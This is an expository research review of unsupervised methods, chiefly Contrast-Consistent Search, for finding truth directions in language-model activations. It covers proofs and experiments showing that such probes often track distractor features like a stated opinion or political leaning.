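They tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. The averages below cover five models and leave out a sixth, which had been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

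| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers, adjusted so that each option is equally common | 67.2% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
| Main direction of variation between paired activations (PCA) | 70.1% |
| Probe trained with correct labels | 83.7% |

The gain from CCS over the models' own answers varied by model. For T5 it was 12.7 points, which accounts for more than half of the average improvement. For RoBERTa, CCS did about two points worse than the model's own answers.

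Other results suggested that CCS had found something that generalizes across datasets. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across datasets, slightly more than probes trained on each dataset separately. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed above 82%. The wrong answers may not have caused the drop, since correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models.

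### Why consistency does not single out truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that CCS's loss is compatible with any set of answers. Let h assign 0 or 1 to each question by any rule at all, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Now take a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The two terms of the loss are:

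- [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0
- min(p⁺, p⁻)² = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0

The loss can't be negative, so this probe is optimal, and its answer to each question is h. The proof requires only a feature that flips between the two texts in each pair, and it never uses the correct answers. With 20 questions, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) possible sets of answers, and each set has a probe with zero loss. People's beliefs also qualify, as long as people accept exactly one text from each pair.

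Probes with a loss above zero have the same problem. Replacing p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ wherever a probe's answer differs from some other rule's gives a new probe that follows the other rule and has the same loss. This second result uses a slightly corrected loss that treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike.

Like the theorem of Lin and colleagues on pooled data, these proofs show that a criterion can't distinguish between rival accounts. A method that uses the criterion may still find the right one. Real probes are also much more limited than the ones in the proof. They are usually linear, so they can use only features that the activations encode in a simple way, which probably don't include the number of letters. The feature a probe finds therefore depends on the inductive bias of the method and the model.

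Farquhar and colleagues tested this with film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of both texts in each pair. CCS and two other unsupervised methods, PCA and clustering, then classified the sentiment of the reviews no better than chance. PCA and clustering sorted the reviews by the added word, and CCS did the same from many of its random starting points. A probe trained with correct labels could classify sentiment well, so the activations still encoded it.

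Another test used opinions, which occur in real datasets, unlike randomly added words such as "banana". Each prompt said that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The unsupervised methods recovered Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This doesn't prove that they found a representation of Alice's beliefs, because, as Farquhar and colleagues note, a probe could get the same result by checking whether Alice's word and the final word of the text match.

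In a subtler test, the prompt described Alice as disliking capitalism and giving the wrong answer whenever a text is about a company, but it did not include her opinion of the text in question. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting point, yet almost half of them gave Alice's answer on texts about companies and were accurate on the others. PCA and clustering mostly gave the right answers.

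A version of T5 with extra training to follow instructions was harder to mislead. Alice's opinion had a clear effect only when it was repeated several times, and the test with companies didn't affect the model's accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the extra training made the model more robust, which gives some hope that better-trained models will be too.

One reply, which Farquhar and colleagues attribute to Burns, is that a model may contain only a few features that behave like truth, so people could list them and pick the right one. This resembles training several rules and choosing between them later, since a handful of labels can be enough to make the choice. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, and each set of beliefs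 can be consistent under negation.

### A professor's opinion and a politician's party

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of methods on more realistic data. Unsupervised elicitation means getting accurate answers from a model without any correct labels. Easy-to-hard generalization means training on easy questions with trusted labels and hoping the result works on hard ones.

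In the first experiment, Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model, had to judge which of two solutions to a school maths problem was more correct. The researchers picked one solution at random and gave it a distinguishing feature. In one version, they stated in the prompt that a professor agreed with its answer. In the others, they gave the solution extra punctuation or put it in the past or future tense.

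| Sign added to one solution | Effect on most methods' accuracy |
|---|---|
| A professor's agreement | A fall of more than 10 percentage points |
| Extra punctuation | A change of at most 5 points |
| Different tense | A change of at most 2 points |

The signs had no relation to which solution was correct, so they aren't biased features in the strict sense, and a modest sample of correct labels would show that they are irrelevant. Without labels, a method needs some other way to select which differences between the solutions to report. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement lowered accuracy the most because it is the most salient of the three signs, meaning that it stands out most in the model's internal state. They didn't measure salience separately, so their evidence for this explanation is the same accuracy figures it is meant to explain.

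The second experiment used political statements whose factual accuracy and political leaning were uncorrelated. Every method mostly followed leaning when the prompt was to judge leaning, and nearly every method still followed leaning more closely than accuracy when the prompt was to judge accuracy. A third dataset contained online comments, where the prompt was to judge whether a comment was sexually explicit and the competing feature was toxicity.

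| Method | What guides it | Asked about accuracy, it followed | Asked about explicitness, it followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped prompting | The model's own earlier answers, used as examples | Leaning | Explicitness |
| CCS or PCA | Unlabelled pairs of texts | Leaning | Toxicity at least about as much |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Correct labels on an easy task, comparing quantities | Leaning | Toxicity at least about as much |
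| CCS with easy labels | Unlabelled pairs and the easy labels | Leaning | Toxicity at least about as much |
| Ensemble of random probes | Many random directions in the activations | Leaning | Toxicity at least about as much |
| Ensemble of PCA probes | Many directions in which paired activations vary | Accuracy at least as much | Toxicity at least about as much |

As in the two versions of Colored MNIST, the data are the same and only the right feature changes. Here, though, the prompt specified in plain words which feature to use, and the methods still mostly failed to use it. The unsupervised probes even had some help from correct labels, which the researchers used to decide which side of each probe meant "true".

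The ensembles combine 128 or 256 probes in the hope that at least one has found the right feature. One version weights the probes by agreement, adding them one at a time and reversing any that disagrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples. This needs no labels, but probes can also agree because they all respond to the same wrong feature.

The other version gives more weight to probes with a higher AUC on the easy task. A probe with an AUC of 0.9 counts about 55 times as much as one at 0.5. But the easy task's comparisons of quantities have no political leaning, so a probe that responds to both truth and leaning could score well on them and still misclassify political statements.

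Canavan and colleagues found that ensembles and combinations with easy labels sometimes did better than the other methods, but none did so reliably. Changing how the activations are normalized, a remedy other researchers had proposed for salient features, did not noticeably help CCS or PCA when the prompt included a professor's opinion.

### Sentence patterns and subject areas

Correct labels don't stop language models from learning biased features either. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can learn to associate a subject area with a sentence pattern, such as an adverb followed by a verb and a name. In the paper's example, a model correctly answers "France" when asked where Paris is located, and gives the same answer to the meaningless question "Where is Paris undefined?"

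To study this in a controlled setting, they trained OLMo-2 models on facts from Wikipedia, using a separate sentence pattern for each kind of fact. They then tested each fact in its usual pattern and in one from another subject area. For example, a fact linking a place to its country might appear in the pattern for genres. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters.

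| Wording of the test prompt | Usual pattern | Pattern from another area |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84% | 50% |
| Random words in the same pattern | 13% | 24% |

The model completed the fact as often with antonyms that broke the prompt's meaning as with synonyms that preserved it, so it was evidently relying on the pattern. It was not relying on the pattern alone, because random words nearly always led to a wrong answer. The smaller models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, showed similar drops when the pattern came from another area.

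Every fact in the training data was correct, but the sentence pattern is still a biased feature because it correlated with the subject area in training and not in the test. The researchers built this correlation in deliberately, and its strength in ordinary models varies. On prompts reworded with synonyms, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on a sentiment task fell from 85% to 48% when the sentence pattern came from another subject area. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy on a sentence-pair task fell only from 84% to 81%.

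### Clear separation is not a sign of truth

If truth were the feature that most clearly separated a model's activations, clustering those activations would be enough to find it. *FiLoRA* (Chung, Han and colleagues, 2026) checked a related idea on three datasets, one of film posters and plots and two of emotional speech. Annotations marked each feature as core (relevant to the task) or spurious.

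Several of the 20 feature groups most informative about the label were mostly spurious. Chung and colleagues then measured how well core features alone and spurious features alone separated the labels. On one measure, the two sets differed only slightly, and in some cases the spurious features did as well or better. On a second measure, the core features did consistently but only modestly better.

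These measurements used counts of annotated features rather than a language model's internal states, so they apply to truth probes only by analogy. The pool from processes A and B supports the same conclusion, because colour is the stronger predictor there whether or not it is the biased feature.

### What would decide whether truth is salient enough

None of these failures shows that models lack a usable representation of truth, and some results suggest they have one. Burns and colleagues sometimes found a good probe from a single pair of texts, and their probes transferred between very different tasks. PCA, which ignores consistency, did almost as well as CCS. This weakens the argument from negation but supports the idea that truth is often prominent enough to find without using consistency. More capable models might represent it more clearly.

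However, truth has to stand out more than every other feature of the data, and the datasets that Burns and colleagues used may have lacked another prominent feature. A single sentence about Alice or a professor was enough to add one. Greater capability could also make other features more prominent, because a better model of the world includes a better model of what people believe. The experiments described here can't show whether it would increase the prominence of truth or of these other features more. Canavan and colleagues tested salient features on only one small model.

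Easy labelled cases can rule out a competing feature only if that feature varies among them independently of the truth. Researchers could rule out political leaning by adding easy political statements from both sides, some true and some false. But cases that are easy because people get them right can't separate truth from human belief. Adding common misconceptions that experts can label correctly, such as the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains, would help, though a probe that predicts what experts believe would also pass that test.

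A decisive test would use questions that people usually get wrong but whose answers researchers can establish by other means. Suppose common belief is right on 400 of 500 questions and wrong on the other 100. A probe that follows belief would score 80% overall and 0% on those 100. A probe that follows truth imperfectly might score 80% overall and 80% on those 100. Because the overall scores are the same, researchers would need to score the 100 questions separately to distinguish the probes.

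The researchers would have to choose every setting, including which side of the probe means "true", without using the test answers. They would have to add competing features, such as a professor's opinion, and repeat the test on models of increasing capability. If truth becomes more salient as models improve, accuracy on the 100 questions should rise and the competing features should matter less. If the probes instead track what people believe, accuracy should stay low, or fall as models get better at predicting those beliefs.

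A low score could also mean that the model didn't have the answer. Burns and colleagues point out that their method works only if the model can judge a statement and does so while processing it. A probe trained with the correct answers to similar questions would help separate these explanations. If that probe succeeds where the unsupervised one fails, the activations contain the answer and the method has picked out something else.

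Distinguishing truth from expert belief would require some questions that experts had also got wrong, or had not settled, when the model was trained. A later experiment or a computer-checked proof could supply the answers. Such questions are scarce, and the model may not have the answers to many of them.
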